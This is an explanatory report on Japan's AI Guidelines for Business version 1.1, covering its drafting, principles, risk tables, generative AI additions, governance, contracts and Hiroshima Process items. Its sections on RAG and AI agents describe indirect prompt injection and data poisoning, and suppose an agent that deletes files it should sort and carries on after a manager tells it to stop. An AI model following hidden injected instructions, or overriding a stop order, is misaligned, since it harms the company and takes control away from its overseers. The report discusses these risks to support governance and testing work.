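# Japan's AI Guidelines for Business, Version 1.1 (March 2025)

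## What the guidelines are and how version 1.1 was made

The AI Guidelines for Business are the Japanese government's guidance for organisations that develop, provide or use artificial intelligence in their work. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC) and the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) write them jointly. The guidelines cover private companies and public bodies, including government departments and municipalities. They have no legal force and carry no penalties. The ministries published version 1.0 on 19 April 2024 and version 1.1 on 28 March 2025. Version 1.2 replaced version 1.1 on 31 March 2026, so a company writing its AI policy today should start from version 1.2.

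### How three guidelines became one

Before 2024, official advice on AI for Japanese companies was spread across several documents. METI's *AI Guidelines for Business Ver 1.0 Compiled* (2024), the press release for the first edition, lists the three that the ministries merged. MIC issued the AI R&D Guidelines in 2017 for those who build AI systems, and the AI Utilization Guidelines in 2019 for those who use them. In 2022, METI issued the Governance Guidelines for Implementation of AI Principles, which gave companies action goals and hypothetical examples of how to meet them. (That METI document was also numbered 1.1, so it is easily confused with the 2025 guidelines.) The Social Principles of Human-Centric AI, a March 2019 government statement based on the values of dignity, diversity and inclusion, and sustainability, underlay all three.

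The push to merge the existing guidelines came in May 2023 from the AI Strategy Council, a panel chaired by Matsuo Yutaka of the University of Tokyo. The council pointed to the spread of generative AI (systems that produce text, images or program code) and called for a discussion of how to revise the guidelines. Each ministry then worked with its own expert committee. The ministries took public comments on a draft from 20 January to 19 February 2024 and held a joint committee meeting on 14 March.

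MIC and METI's *Outline of “AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.1”* (2025) traces the common principles and the chapters for particular kinds of business to MIC's two earlier guidelines, and the chapter on company governance to METI's.

### Soft law, risk and agile governance

In the preface to *AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.1* (2025), MIC and METI explain why they chose soft law, meaning official rules that guide conduct without being legally binding. They say that Japan looks to AI to make up for a workforce that is shrinking as the population ages, that legislation lags behind such a fast-moving technology, and that rules with detailed obligations might hold back innovation. The same passage appears in MIC and METI's *AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.0* (2024).

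The ministries call their method "goal-based", meaning that they describe the result they want and let each company decide how to achieve it. For example, they ask businesses to keep logs so that someone can later check how an AI system reached a decision. A rule-based regulation would set one recording frequency and retention period for everyone, but the ministries let each business choose its own according to the technology and its purpose.

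Existing law still applies in full, including the statutes on personal information and intellectual property. The only sanction the preface mentions for falling short of the guidelines themselves is that a company may lose business if society finds its efforts inadequate.

Whether that is enough depends on how companies behave, which METI's expert group discussed on 17 March 2025 when it met to review the draft of version 1.1. According to the minutes, METI's *第6回 ＡＩ事業者ガイドライン検討会 議事要旨* (2025), one member recalled the worry that a law with penalties would stall innovation if passed while the technology was still immature. The member added that Japanese companies often act on soft law, but that legislation would have to follow if unethical development or use appeared. The minutes include no figures to support the claim about companies. Other members asked the government to survey whether businesses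 were following the guidelines.

MIC's minutes of its meeting ten days earlier, *AIネットワーク社会推進会議（第30回） AIガバナンス検討会（第26回） 合同会議 議事概要* (2025), record that a member named Hayashi asked whether a company that had searched properly for risks and still missed one would escape liability, and what would induce companies to cooperate with an investigation. Yamano, an MIC official, answered that following the guidelines makes it easier to build sound governance, and that developers of the most advanced models could gain from reporting publicly on their conduct under the Hiroshima Process, the G7's initiative on advanced AI. Yamano did not offer an exemption from liability, which guidance without legal force could hardly grant.

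The advice also follows a risk-based approach, which means matching the effort spent on precautions to the size and likelihood of the harm. MIC and METI say this guards against both too little care, which can cause social conflict that blocks the use of AI, and too much, which can block it directly or cancel out its benefits. A company following this approach would check a tool for screening loan applicants far more closely than one for drafting meeting notes.

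Agile governance is a repeated cycle, which the ministries contrast with procedures that stay fixed once written. It runs as follows:

1. The company analyses the benefits and risks of an AI system over its whole life, along with public acceptance and outside conditions.
2. It decides whether to go ahead at all and, if so, sets goals for governing the system.
3. It designs a management system to meet those goals and puts it into operation, keeping outsiders informed.
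4. It monitors whether the management system works, and improves it.
5. It repeats the analysis when regulation or other outside conditions change, and revises the goals if necessary.

The ministries apply the same thinking to their own text, which they describe as a "living document" and revise as the technology develops.

### Whom the guidelines address

The guidelines divide businesses into three roles. An AI developer builds AI systems, which includes collecting data and training models. An AI provider builds AI systems into applications, products or processes and offers them as a service. An AI business user uses the system or service in its own work. For example, a developer might train a language model, a provider might turn it into a customer-service chatbot, and a retailer, as the business user, might put the chatbot on its website. One organisation can hold several roles at once.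 Providers or business users who retrain a model should look after its safety as a developer would.

The scope of the guidelines excludes anyone who uses AI outside work, such as the shopper who types a question into the chatbot, and anyone who benefits or suffers from an AI service without using AI for business. The guidelines do include what businesses should do for these people. The retailer, for instance, should try to spare its customers unexpected disadvantages. The scope also excludes people and companies that supply data, because the ministries place responsibility for handling the data on those who receive it. These roles and exclusions were already in MIC and METI's first edition.

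At the March 2025 meeting of the METI group, a member said they expected application providers to matter more as generative AI spread, and asked whether the definition of a provider still matched reality. The same doubt about the role categories appears a year later among the expert opinions in MIC and METI's *AI事業者ガイドラインの令和７年度更新内容* (2026), the slides prepared for the next revision. Version 1.2 still kept separate chapters for the three roles, as MIC and METI's *AI事業者ガイドライン（第1.2版）概要* (2026) shows.

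### Ten principles, a main text and an appendix

Ten common guiding principles apply to all three roles. Each organisation should address seven of them itself: human-centricity, safety, fairness, privacy protection, security, transparency and accountability. Organisations should work with the rest of society on the other three: education and literacy, fair competition, and innovation. Human-centricity is the foundation for the other principles, and under it businesses should not violate human rights guaranteed by the Japanese constitution or recognised internationally.

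For some principles, MIC and METI add tasks for each role. Under fairness, a developer should look for bias in training data and algorithms, a provider in the service's configuration and data, and a business user in the data and instructions its staff enter. The principles can also conflict. Pursuing accuracy may harm privacy or fairness, and protecting privacy too strictly may reduce transparency. The ministries set no order of priority for these conflicts and leave the developer to decide based on business risks and social impact. This is flexible but gives companies little help in hard cases.

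The guidelines come in two volumes, a main text and a much longer appendix. The main text describes the kind of society that AI should serve and the principles that follow from it. It opens with definitions, sets out the principles and governance cycle that apply to everyone, and then gives a chapter to each role. The appendix covers how to put this into practice, following the order of the main text with explanations and worked examples. It also includes notes on contracts, a checklist, hypothetical cases involving several roles, and references to overseas guidelines. The ministries advise businesses that have not yet decided on specific measures to concentrate on the relevant parts of the appendix.

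### The versions and the 2025 revision

MIC and METI's *AI事業者ガイドライン（第1.01版）* (2024), a minor edition between versions 1.0 and 1.1, is dated 22 November 2024. MIC's *令和６年度 AIネットワーク社会推進会議・AIガバナンス検討会 活動について* (2024), a planning note from December, describes that edition as bringing the text up to date and schedules a fuller revision for the end of the fiscal year in March. The Japanese original of that revision, MIC and METI's *AI事業者ガイドライン（第1.1版）* (2025), is dated 28 March 2025. The provisional English translation followed on 4 April.

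The ministries have no fixed timetable for new editions. In July 2025 the METI official 永野 (2025), in *AIガバナンス関連施策の最新動向*, gave the pace as about one or two updates a year. A year later the law firm Oh-Ebashi (2026) still described version 1.2 as the latest.

The minor edition, version 1.01, matters for establishing what was new in 2025. The ministries' marked-up copy of the main text, MIC and METI's *AI事業者ガイドライン* (2025), and a client note by the law firm Anderson Mori & Tomotsune (2025) both compare version 1.1 with version 1.01. They therefore do not mark passages added in November 2024 as changes, although these would be new to a reader who knew only version 1.0. Version 1.01 also added a footnote on a government study group that began work on AI legislation in August 2024. Version 1.1 replaced that footnote with a reference to the group's interim report.

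MIC and METI prepared version 1.1 through their committees. According to their slides for the meetings of 7 and 17 March, *AI事業者ガイドラインの令和６年度更新内容* (2025), the ministries gathered suggestions from committee members, sent questionnaires to businesses, interviewed some of them and studied developments in Japan and abroad. Committee members had complained that the text had too little on newer kinds of generative AI and too few examples from small companies. They also wanted a clearer division of responsibility when generative AI is involved. Businesses reported trouble applying the risk-based approach and a shortage of skilled staff, and the ministries used the interviews to collect ways to handle both problems. The ministries deferred other suggestions to later years.

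The slides group the changes under seven headings:

1. AI risks: more examples, a new classification, and links from each risk to the common principles.
2. Contracts: typical kinds of AI contract, and advice on dividing responsibility between the parties.
3. Generative AI: passages on systems that combine text, images and other media, on program code written by AI, on AI agents, and on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model looks up documents and uses them in its answer.
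4. Governance cases: new examples from the IT group NTT DATA, the start-up Ubie and the city of Kobe, with practical advice on risk and staffing.
5. Recent developments: updated references to policy in Japan and abroad, including the Hiroshima Process and the EU's AI Act.
6. Terms: clearer treatment of "bias" and "transparency", and consistent wording for "diversity and inclusion".
7. Other: links from the table of contents to the pages.

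### What committee members said of the draft

Both committees received the draft well. Members of the METI group found it more practical than before and liked the cases from a start-up and a local government. At the MIC meeting, Hirano, who chairs the ministry's AI governance study group, thought the work on risks was especially important. Hirano said that abstract argument leads governments to regulate either too heavily, as with the EU's AI Act, or too lightly, and that concrete examples of harm help them avoid both.

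One member of the METI group doubted that users would notice much difference from version 1.0, since the main text had gained little more than notes. Yamano had told the MIC meeting that the ministries had deliberately left the basic ideas largely unchanged and put most of the new material in the appendix. In the marked-up copy, most of the changes to the preface and the opening principles are footnotes and updated references. A company that had already based its policy on the main text of version 1.0 would have had little to rewrite, but it would have had good reason to read the new appendix.

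Members also questioned who would benefit from the guidelines. One with a role in company management said that the published cases still came mainly from very large firms, whereas most companies are smaller and use AI without developing it. Another asked how the guidelines would reach small businesses that belong to no trade association. Several members asked what status the guidelines would have if parliament passed the AI bill it was then considering, which later became the AI Promotion Act.

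At the MIC meeting, Narihara thought the draft's risk example of discrimination in triage, the sorting of patients by urgency, was too narrow to represent discrimination in general. Narihara also asked the ministries to separate harms that a company can address from those it cannot, such as mass unemployment. Ogura, an MIC official, agreed to keep working on the distinction. Nakagawa objected that the draft treated hallucination, meaning false or unintended output, as simply bad, even though an unintended result in image generation can be the start of something creative.

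The most practical objection came from a METI group member with experience of AI projects. Under the guidelines' human-centricity principle, businesses should not make or use AI that aims to improperly manipulate people's decisions or emotions. (The word "improperly" is in the Japanese text but not the English translation.) The member said project teams often disagreed about what this rules out. The member asked whether it covers a support bot that calms angry customers, a workplace bot that motivates staff, or a tutor that coaxes children into studying, and requested more examples or an explanation of the reasoning. Version 1.1 includes the clause but still does not define "improperly".

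A member noticed that a footnote still called Britain's AI Security Institute the AI Safety Institute, its name until February. The published text uses the new name. The METI group agreed without objection to leave the final edits to the committee chairs, and the ministries published version 1.1 eleven days later.

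## How version 1.1 classifies AI risks

Version 1.1 added two tables on risk to the appendix. One sorts 21 examples of harm from AI into groups. The other matches each example with the relevant common guiding principles and, for many examples, with tasks for the developer, provider and business user. MIC and METI want businesses to use the tables to survey the risks as fully as they can and then plan their responses.

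The first edition had a shorter list. MIC and METI's *AI事業者ガイドライン（第1.0版） 別添（付属資料）概要* (2024), which outlines that edition's appendix, divides 15 risks into those that conventional AI already carried and those that generative AI made apparent. A company could tell from this grouping which type of AI a risk came with, but not at what point in a system's operation to look for it.

### Technical and social risks

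The new classification depends on whether a risk is peculiar to AI. Technical risks mainly are. Social risks existed before AI, and either arise with AI as well or grow worse because of it. Data poisoning is technical: an attacker slips bad examples into the data from which a model learns, which is possible only with a system that learns. Fraud is social, because swindlers posed as relatives in trouble long before software could copy a voice. (In the appendix's example, a woman received a call in her daughter's voice and a demand for a million dollars in ransom.)

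The ministries then sort the technical risks by stage and the social risks by the field they affect:

| Group | Stage or field | Risks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | Training and input | Data poisoning and other attacks on AI systems |
| Technical | Output | Biased, discriminatory or inconsistent output; false output, including hallucination |
| Technical | Response afterwards | Black-box decisions and lack of explanation |
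| Social | Ethics and law | Mishandling of personal information; accidents that threaten life; discrimination in triage; over-reliance |
| Social | Economy | Financial loss; leaks of confidential information; job loss; concentration of data and profit; breaches of professional licensing rules |
| Social | Information | False information; harm to democracy; filter bubbles and echo chambers; loss of diversity and inclusion; reproduction of bias |
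| Social | Environment | Energy use and other environmental burdens |

The social risks also include misuse and intellectual property infringement, which concern both law and the economy. MIC and METI call the classification a proposal. They drew on several earlier schemes, including the risk management framework of the US standards agency NIST and an introduction to AI governance by the lawyer Habuka Hiroki.

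Six of the 21 risks had no heading of their own in version 1.01. Four of them are new, namely over-reliance, financial loss, job loss, and the concentration of data and profit. The ministries separated the other two, discrimination in triage and harm to democracy, from broader entries. Financial loss includes the damages a company may have to pay when its AI system seriously infringes someone's rights. The entry on job loss cites a labour ministry study group, which expected AI to lighten workloads and raise productivity but noted fears of unemployment and wider inequality. The entry on concentration also notes that countries with minority languages may have no high-performing AI in those languages.

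The ministries also reworded some of the older entries. They widened "copyright" to intellectual property and softened the description of a recruitment service that used AI to predict which students would drop out of selection or decline a job offer. Version 1.01 reported that the service broke the laws on personal information and employment security. Version 1.1 reports only that the service's opaque use of personal information caused concern and that the service closed. The older wording was more useful to a company because it showed that the conduct was illegal as well as unpopular.

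MIC and METI say that some of the 21 risks are beyond the power of any one business, and that a business need not tackle every risk at once but should know that such things can happen. They do not identify the risks that are beyond a single business. This caution was already in the draft, so it does not fully meet Narihara's request at the MIC meeting to clearly separate the risks one business can address from those it cannot.

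### Following one risk through the tables

The appendix describes a hiring tool at an unnamed Company A. Recruiting departments across the company's worldwide group use it as one source of information when they screen written applications. The recruiting departments gave the company's AI development department past applications and a record of who had received an offer. The AI development department is the AI developer because it used this data to train a model that classifies new applications as a pass or a fail. The systems and personnel development departments are the provider, and the recruiting departments are the business user. The applicants, who have the most to lose, fall outside the three roles.

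Elsewhere, the appendix describes an IT company that trained a similar tool on ten years of résumés, most of them from men. The tool learned to prefer men. The company tried to correct it, but concluded that it would discriminate in some other way and stopped using it.

If Company A looks for this danger in the classification, it will find it under biased output. The second table leads from there to fairness, the third of the ten principles, and to four tasks. Each task has a label made up of a letter for the role and the number of the principle. In the main text, MIC and METI set out the tasks as follows:

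- **D-3 i (developer, data):** manage the quality of the training data, use a representative dataset, and check the system for unfair bias, meaning a disadvantage to particular people or groups that nobody can reasonably explain.
- **D-3 ii (developer, model):** look for bias in the other parts that shape the output, such as users' instructions, the information the model consults and any outside services connected to it.
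- **P-3 i (provider):** check the data when the service starts, monitor inputs, outputs and the grounds for decisions, and ask the developer to reassess the model if necessary. The provider should also consider whether the way the service presents its results unduly narrows the user's judgement.
- **U-3 i (business user):** pay attention to bias in the data and instructions that staff enter.

Company A's first task would include checking how many women are in the past applications and whether earlier recruiters favoured men. Deleting the applicants' gender would not be enough. The ministries warn in a footnote that a model may infer such an attribute from related information and bias can also come from a combination of attributes.

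Each department's tasks cover where to look for bias, but the ministries set no limit on how much is acceptable, such as a maximum gap between the pass rates of men and women. They accept that some bias will remain and ask businesses to judge whether it is tolerable in view of human rights and cultural diversity. The IT company made this kind of judgement when it gave up its tool, and the tables would not have made the decision easier. Dividing the work is simpler for Company A because all three roles are within one group. With an outside developer, the division would also depend on the contract.

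### Over-reliance and the gaps in the second table

Company A's recruiters might also accept whatever the model recommends. The appendix lists this as over-reliance and reports that companies have faced criticism or demands for an explanation after adopting AI judgements unchanged in hiring and other important decisions. The same entry covers emotional dependence, citing a person who became mentally dependent on a chatbot.

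The table links over-reliance only to the first principle, human-centricity. The ministries list no role-specific tasks under that principle, so a recruiting department reading across the row finds none for its role. They do say that every role should still apply the common principle where the table is blank. In a footnote to the main text, they also suggest training people to understand the weaknesses of AI and having them work out their own reasons before they approve an AI system's judgement. Company A could, for instance, require recruiters to write down why they agree with a rejection before they confirm it.

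The guidelines also assign no role-specific tasks for job loss, the concentration of data and profit, filter bubbles or energy use. This is understandable for job loss, which no single company can prevent. It is harder to justify for over-reliance, because a provider decides how prominently to display a score and a business user decides whether staff may override it.

### What "bias" and "transparency" mean

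Committee members had asked for clearer terms, and version 1.1 explains two of them in footnotes to the main text. One is "bias", which the ministries use as a collective term. Bias can be statistical, as when a sample does not represent the population, or psychological, as when people rely on fixed assumptions, follow the prejudices of their group or let their feelings and interests guide them. The footnote also cites NIST's three categories of bias in AI, which are systemic, statistical and computational, and human. Systemic bias comes from existing rules, norms and practices.

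Company A's tool could have all of these at once. Its past applications might include too few women, the recruiters who judged them might have preferred men, and the company's usual practices might have discouraged women from applying. More data would help only with the first problem.

The meaning of "transparency" varies more between authorities. NIST distinguishes transparency (what happened in a system) from explainability (how it reached a decision) and interpretability (why it did so, and what the decision means in context). Under the EU's AI Act, transparency includes telling people that they are dealing with AI, telling users what the system can and cannot do, and informing affected people of their rights. The international standards committee on AI defines it as giving appropriate information to the parties concerned. MIC and METI use the word broadly for anything to do with disclosing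 information. They reserve "accountability" for bearing factual and legal responsibility and making the preparations this requires.

The ministries warn that countries also differ on who must disclose, to whom and for what purpose. A company that meets the guidelines' standard of transparency therefore cannot assume that it meets the EU's. Both transparency and accountability apply to the risk of black-box decisions. In the appendix's example, reports spread online that a credit card gave women lower limits than men with the same income. A financial regulator investigated and asked the company to justify its algorithm, but the company could not explain how the algorithm worked.

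### The additions on generative AI

Version 1.1 has new passages on four technologies, covering both their benefits and their risks:

| Technology | Expected benefits | Added risks |
|---|---|---|
| Multimodal models, which combine text, images, sound or other data | Wider use in fields such as medicine and education; better reasoning and analysis | Harder maintenance and fault-finding; greater energy use; convincing output that misleads people or infringes rights |
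| RAG | Fewer false answers; visible sources; cheaper updates | Leaks; indirect prompt injection and other abuse; more uniform answers |
| Program code written by AI | Fast, cheap code; fewer human errors; programming without advanced skills | Faulty code that causes accidents; security holes; infringement of others' rights |
| AI agents | More advanced automation and higher productivity | More complex and serious accidents, over-reliance and job loss |

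The ministries present the benefits as expectations and give no measurements to support them. They are most specific about the benefits of RAG. A model that looks up documents before it answers can draw on them as well as its training, which should reduce hallucination. It can also show the reader which documents it used. A company can add new documents without retraining the model, which saves money.

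The risks of RAG come from the same connection to outside material. If a company links a model to its internal files, the model may show confidential information to people who should not see it. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the model will later read, such as a web page, and the model may follow them as if they came from its user. The ministries note that answers tend to become alike when people use the same model in the same way, and that RAG may speed this up. They therefore advise that RAG may not suit work that calls for variety or originality. A company might reasonably use it to answer questions about staff rules but not to think up advertising slogans.

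The ministries' claims about code are harder to reconcile. They expect AI to prevent human error and to let people program without advanced skills, but they also warn that the code may be wrong, inefficient or insecure, flaws that people without those skills would struggle to notice. In the main text, they ask businesses to consider the safety and security of the code they generate, but that passage does not require a skilled person to review it.

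The ministries suggest keeping human judgement in the process for multimodal models, with aids such as watermarks that identify output as AI-generated. They also suggest saving energy by using smaller models and matching the model to the task.

### AI agents and loss of control

Version 1.1 says little about AI agents, which it describes only as autonomous AI systems. The appendix covers their benefits in one short paragraph. Their risks appear only in a footnote, which warns that agents may make accidents, over-reliance and job loss more complex and more serious. The footnote does not explain how, and neither table has a row for agents.

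Loss of human control also has no row, although the main text addresses it. Under the safety principle, businesses should keep AI systems under human control, with regular and objective monitoring where necessary. They should do more when possible rights violations are more serious or more likely. Tasks D-2 ii for developers and P-2 i for providers both mention the danger that connected robots become uncontrollable, with guardrails (technical restrictions on what a system may do) as a suggested way to limit it.

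A maker of warehouse robots could still find this advice through the tables, because they link life-threatening accidents to safety, and safety to D-2 and P-2. A company that lets an agent work in its accounts or customer records would have more trouble. If the agent deleted files it was supposed to sort and carried on after a manager told it to stop, there would be no attack, leak or false statement to look up. To find the advice, the company would already have to know that controllability belongs under safety.

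The ministries say that the listed risks are representative examples, that some are hypothetical, and that the list is not complete. Principles other than those in the second table may also apply. This is a fair defence against such criticism, since no list could foresee every failure. But the ministries also designed the classification to help businesses understand risks as comprehensively as possible, and a small company may well treat the list as complete. The omission of loss of control is surprising because the ministries had already named it in the main text.

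### What changed in version 1.2

MIC and METI set out their plans for version 1.2 in slides dated 12 March 2026, 19 days before they published that version. The slides define an AI agent as an AI system that senses its environment and acts autonomously to achieve a particular goal. Physical AI gathers information about its surroundings through sensors, decides how best to achieve a set purpose, and acts on the real world through motors or other machinery. The ministries expect agents to coordinate work across several systems, and physical AI to ease labour shortages, improve safety and help with care and daily life.

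The planned text on risks is much more detailed than the old footnote. Agents and physical AI may act in ways people did not intend, and their complexity may make them harder to control. They receive information through many channels and connect to many outside systems, which gives attackers more ways to get in. An agent may also send internal data outside the company without permission.

The slides add precautions for each role:

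- **Developers** should limit the data a system handles to what it needs and check that nobody has tampered with the models they use. They should also remember that when a language model gives reasons for a decision, it is producing a plausible account and not revealing how it decided.
- **Providers** should build in points where a person decides, restrict the tools an agent can reach, and give it only the permissions it needs. With physical AI, they should also delete data left on the hardware.
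- **Business users** should regularly check the record of what the system has done, and leave decisions with serious consequences to a person. They should also keep enough expertise in-house, since code that an agent wrote may be hard to maintain.

These precautions would help the company with the file-deleting agent far more than version 1.1 does. However, the slides describe only one change to the two tables, and it concerns discrimination. The ministries postponed fuller treatment of "agentic AI", a related term, until the following fiscal year. In the meantime, they planned only to note that it may amplify risks.

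Version 1.2 corrects a weakness in how version 1.1 classifies discrimination. Version 1.1 treats discriminatory output as a technical risk but discrimination in triage as a social one. The ministries reasoned that people cannot tell whether an output is discriminatory from technical features alone, because this also takes legal and ethical judgement. They therefore moved discriminatory output to ethics and law, where it replaced the narrower entry on triage. Bias as a technical property remained a technical risk. In Company A's case, a skewed model would now be a technical risk and the unfair rejection of women a social one, but both would still lead to fairness and the same four tasks.

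This also answers Narihara's complaint that triage was too narrow an example of discrimination. Nakagawa had objected in the same meeting that hallucination is not always bad, and the ministries planned to add a note that it can have benefits. They also planned to divide over-reliance into emotional dependence and dependence in decision-making, add risks in education, and note that a company can suffer financial loss as well as cause it. Other planned changes would explain how to rank risks by size and likelihood, and remind businesses to consider whether a precaution is feasible.

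## Company governance, contracts and the Hiroshima Process commitments

To help companies decide who will deal with the risks they have identified and how, the appendix turns the agile governance cycle into 14 action goals. MIC and METI consider these goals important for every business whose AI could pose some risk to society. They give practical advice and examples from imaginary companies under each goal, and businesses can choose whether to use or adapt these.

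### What every organisation should do

The central task is to compare each AI system with the company's own aims. Senior managers set an AI governance goal, for example in a written AI policy. Staff then look for gaps between the system and this goal, and judge how severe and how frequent the resulting harm could be. The ministries want someone from outside the project to take part in this assessment. If the company cannot reasonably accept the risk, it should rethink the system, but the ministries do not consider a gap alone a reason to ban it.

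The amount of governance work depends on the company. In one hypothetical example, a small developer writes its policy on about one sheet of A4 after its managers and employees have discussed real incidents. In another, a company with many departments sends every project to a committee of people who do not work on that project.

A company whose AI carries only minor risks may do without a policy, but the ministries then expect it to publish that decision and its reasons. They expect the same of a company that does not assess its own experience and skill with AI, or does not disclose how it governs AI. This resembles the "comply or explain" rule in corporate governance codes, which lets a company depart from a recommendation if it explains why. The approach lets small firms do less while showing outsiders what they have chosen not to do.

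### The additions on risk, staff and executives

Version 1.1 adds advice for businesses that had trouble applying the risk-based approach. They should choose controls separately for each use case, service or product. A bank that uses one language model both to summarise meetings and to answer customers' questions about loans would therefore need two sets of controls.

The ministries also give an example of a risk review, drawn from their interviews with businesses. The company in the example checks transparency, fairness, reliability, disclosure that it uses AI, protection of intellectual property, and any other matters. For each, it lists possible risks and a minimum control. Under transparency, one risk is that nobody has saved earlier versions of a model, so the company cannot investigate a decision afterwards. The control is to keep the data used to train the model. The department that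 provides or uses the AI judges whether each risk is present and how to control it, and a risk assessment department then checks that judgement.

Other companies could easily copy this two-stage check, in which people who know the system do the first assessment and people with less stake in it do the second. The list needs more care. Keeping the training data does not preserve the model, because retraining on the same data may produce a different one. Privacy and security, two of the common guiding principles, have no heading of their own among the six and would have to go under "anything else".

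To address the shortage of skilled staff, the ministries suggest that a company define the people and skills it needs to run its AI controls, so that it knows what to teach. It can also use examples and good practice from AI associations in its training. This advice helps a company train its existing staff, but it would do little for a small business that has nobody to spare and belongs to no association. One member of the METI group had worried about businesses of this kind.

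A new footnote reminds executives that they may be held responsible for managing and supervising AI governance. The ministries do not cite a law or court case, or say what supervision would be adequate, but their other advice gives some idea. They suggest that a company set up an AI ethics committee that answers to the board, or report on AI governance at board meetings. An executive who had done so could at least show afterwards what the board knew and decided.

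### Who assesses risk in the three new cases

Version 1.1 also adds three real cases, which the ministries' slides outline as follows:

| Organisation | Who assesses risk | How |
|---|---|---|
| NTT DATA | A dedicated AI Governance Office, with a contact point in each group company | An assessment of the risk, followed by help in responding to it |
| Ubie | A risk assessment team, separate from the team that promotes the use of AI | Close cooperation between the two teams, to keep up with rapid change despite limited staff |
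| Kobe City | The outline names no assessor | Ten assessment items, with attention to whether the use of AI affects residents |

NTT DATA supports its office with group-wide AI principles, a risk management policy, internal rules and staff training. Ubie cannot do all this alone, so it relies on industry associations for news about technology and policy, and helps write its industry's guidelines. Kobe is the only one of the three whose rules are based on a law. The city passed an AI ordinance, drew up guidelines under it, and wrote separate guidelines for staff who use generative AI.

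Ubie is probably the most useful model for a small firm, because it separates the people who want to use AI from those who judge the risk, and it doesn't require a large department. The appendix already described a different approach at ABEJA, a start-up with about 100 employees, where a member of staff with legal and ethical expertise reviews every project while checking its contracts and sends the hardest ones to a panel of outside experts. At the electronics group Panasonic, development teams check their own products against a checklist that software tailors to each product, and an ethics committee analyses the results.

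All these arrangements fit the ministries' advice to involve someone from outside the project, except perhaps Kobe's, where the outline does not make this clear. The slides do not include the number of projects each organisation changed or stopped, so readers cannot tell which arrangement catches the most problems.

### Contracts and liability after an accident

A company that buys AI from outside also has to agree with its supplier on who does what. Appendix 6 is a set of notes on METI's contract guidelines for AI and data, which date from 2019. Contracts have since become more varied, and version 1.1 adds three typical kinds:

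- A contract for a general-purpose service covers a ready-made product, such as a chat assistant sold by subscription.
- A contract for a customised service covers an existing product that the supplier adapts, for instance by connecting the assistant to the customer's own files.
- A contract for new development covers a system that the supplier builds for the customer. In one of the appendix's examples, a manufacturer hires another company to develop a model that spots defective parts.

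The ministries expect contracts to involve more parties and more layers, and new kinds of contract to appear. They refer readers to METI's February 2025 checklist for contracts on using and developing AI.

Committee members had asked for a clearer division of responsibility. The ministries acknowledge in reply that no clear standard exists for who bears what responsibility after an accident. Some businesses therefore cannot estimate what an accident might cost them, and hesitate to adopt AI or give up on it. The ministries suggest three remedies:

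- The parties should cooperate in sharing the risk.
- They may find insurance useful in some cases.
- They should review the contract as circumstances change, because an accident may be of a kind that nobody foresaw when they signed it.

The ministries also warn that a supplier may weaken its security or help its competitors if it discloses too much about its system to the other parties.

Elsewhere in the appendix, MIC and METI advise giving responsibility to whoever can reduce the risk. In the defect-detection example, the developer would be responsible for how it trained the model, and the manufacturer would be responsible for telling the developer when its parts or lighting changed.

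The appendix describes two imaginary companies whose contracts did not protect them from every risk. The first, a developer, uses contracts that make the provider bear the cost of accidents in operation unless the developer is at fault. Late in one project, the developer noticed a risk in how the provider would run the system, advised a redesign and had to pay part of the cost. It now shares its risk assessment method with providers early on. The second company, a provider, used METI's model contract, under which the developer must work with due care but does not guarantee the system's performance. The provider assumed that the developer was responsible for any explanation. It then realised that its customers would ask it first, and that its reputation would suffer if it had no answer.

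A third imaginary company considers insurance for uses of AI that benefit society greatly but occasionally cause financial loss. Insurance can pay for such losses quickly, but it helps less when a biased model rejects a job applicant, who may want a fair decision more than money.

These remedies give companies a way to negotiate, but no default answer if they fail to agree. The remedies will help least with general-purpose services, where a small customer often has to accept the supplier's standard terms. A contract also binds only those who sign it, so a pedestrian injured by a delivery robot can still make a claim against any of the companies involved.

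### The twelve items for advanced AI

Businesses that work with advanced AI systems have further commitments from the Hiroshima Process. The G7 began it after its May 2023 summit in Hiroshima to discuss international rules on generative AI. In October 2023, the G7 leaders issued a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. In December, their digital ministers adopted a wider framework with two sets of guiding principles, one for these developers and one for everyone involved in AI.

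MIC and METI restate the principles in Part 2 D of the main text as items I to XII, and link each to their own common guiding principles:

| Item | What businesses should do | Linked principles |
|---|---|---|
| I | Find, assess and reduce risks throughout development, including before release | Safety, transparency, accountability |
| II | Find and fix weaknesses and misuse after release | Security, accountability |
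| III | Publish what the system can and cannot do, and its proper uses | Transparency, accountability |
| IV | Share information and report incidents | Security, transparency, accountability, innovation |
| V | Adopt and disclose policies on governance and risk | Privacy, accountability |
| VI | Invest in physical security, cybersecurity and protection against insiders | Security |
| VII | Help people recognise AI-generated content, for example with watermarks, where technically possible | Transparency |
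| VIII | Give priority to research on reducing risks | Innovation |
| IX | Give priority to AI for problems such as climate change, health and education | Innovation |
| X | Support international technical standards | Innovation |
| XI | Control the quality of data and protect personal data and intellectual property | Safety, fairness |
| XII | Promote trustworthy and responsible use | Security, education and literacy |

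Item XI concerns personal data, but the ministries do not link it to privacy. A company that looked only for items linked to privacy would find item V and miss item XI.

Developers of advanced AI should comply with all twelve items and with the code of conduct. Providers and business users should follow items I to XI to an appropriate extent, because parts of them make sense only for developers. Item XII applies to everyone who deals with advanced AI systems, and includes teaching people about dangers such as disinformation and sharing information about new risks.

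The ministries do not explain what extent is appropriate. A provider that builds a chatbot on someone else's model cannot control how the developer trained the model, but it can watch for misuse under item II and tell users that they are talking to a machine under item VII.

It is also unclear which developers the items cover. The ministries use the Hiroshima definition of advanced AI systems, which covers the most advanced systems, including the leading foundation models and generative AI systems, but sets no numerical threshold, such as an amount of computing power. ABEJA, for example, planned to consult the guidelines while building a Japanese language model with backing from NEDO, a public research funding agency. It would have to decide for itself whether the model counted as advanced.

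### From principle to practice: item I

Under the guiding principle in item I, developers should take appropriate measures against risk throughout a system's life, including before release. The code of conduct adds that they should document these measures, update them regularly, and work with other sectors to assess and adopt them.

Under Part 2 D, developers should combine several testing methods and use both internal and independent external tests. These methods include red teaming, in which testers look for weaknesses from an attacker's point of view. Developers should then address the weaknesses they find, and should try to keep their development decisions traceable to support the tests. Under item II, they should monitor the system after release at intervals that suit the level of risk. The code of conduct encourages them to consider rewarding outsiders who report weaknesses responsibly.

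A company that has trained a large language model might hire outside specialists to try to make the model help with a cyberattack. The company would fix the weaknesses they found, test again, and keep a record of each step. After release, it might offer a reward to anyone who found another weakness.

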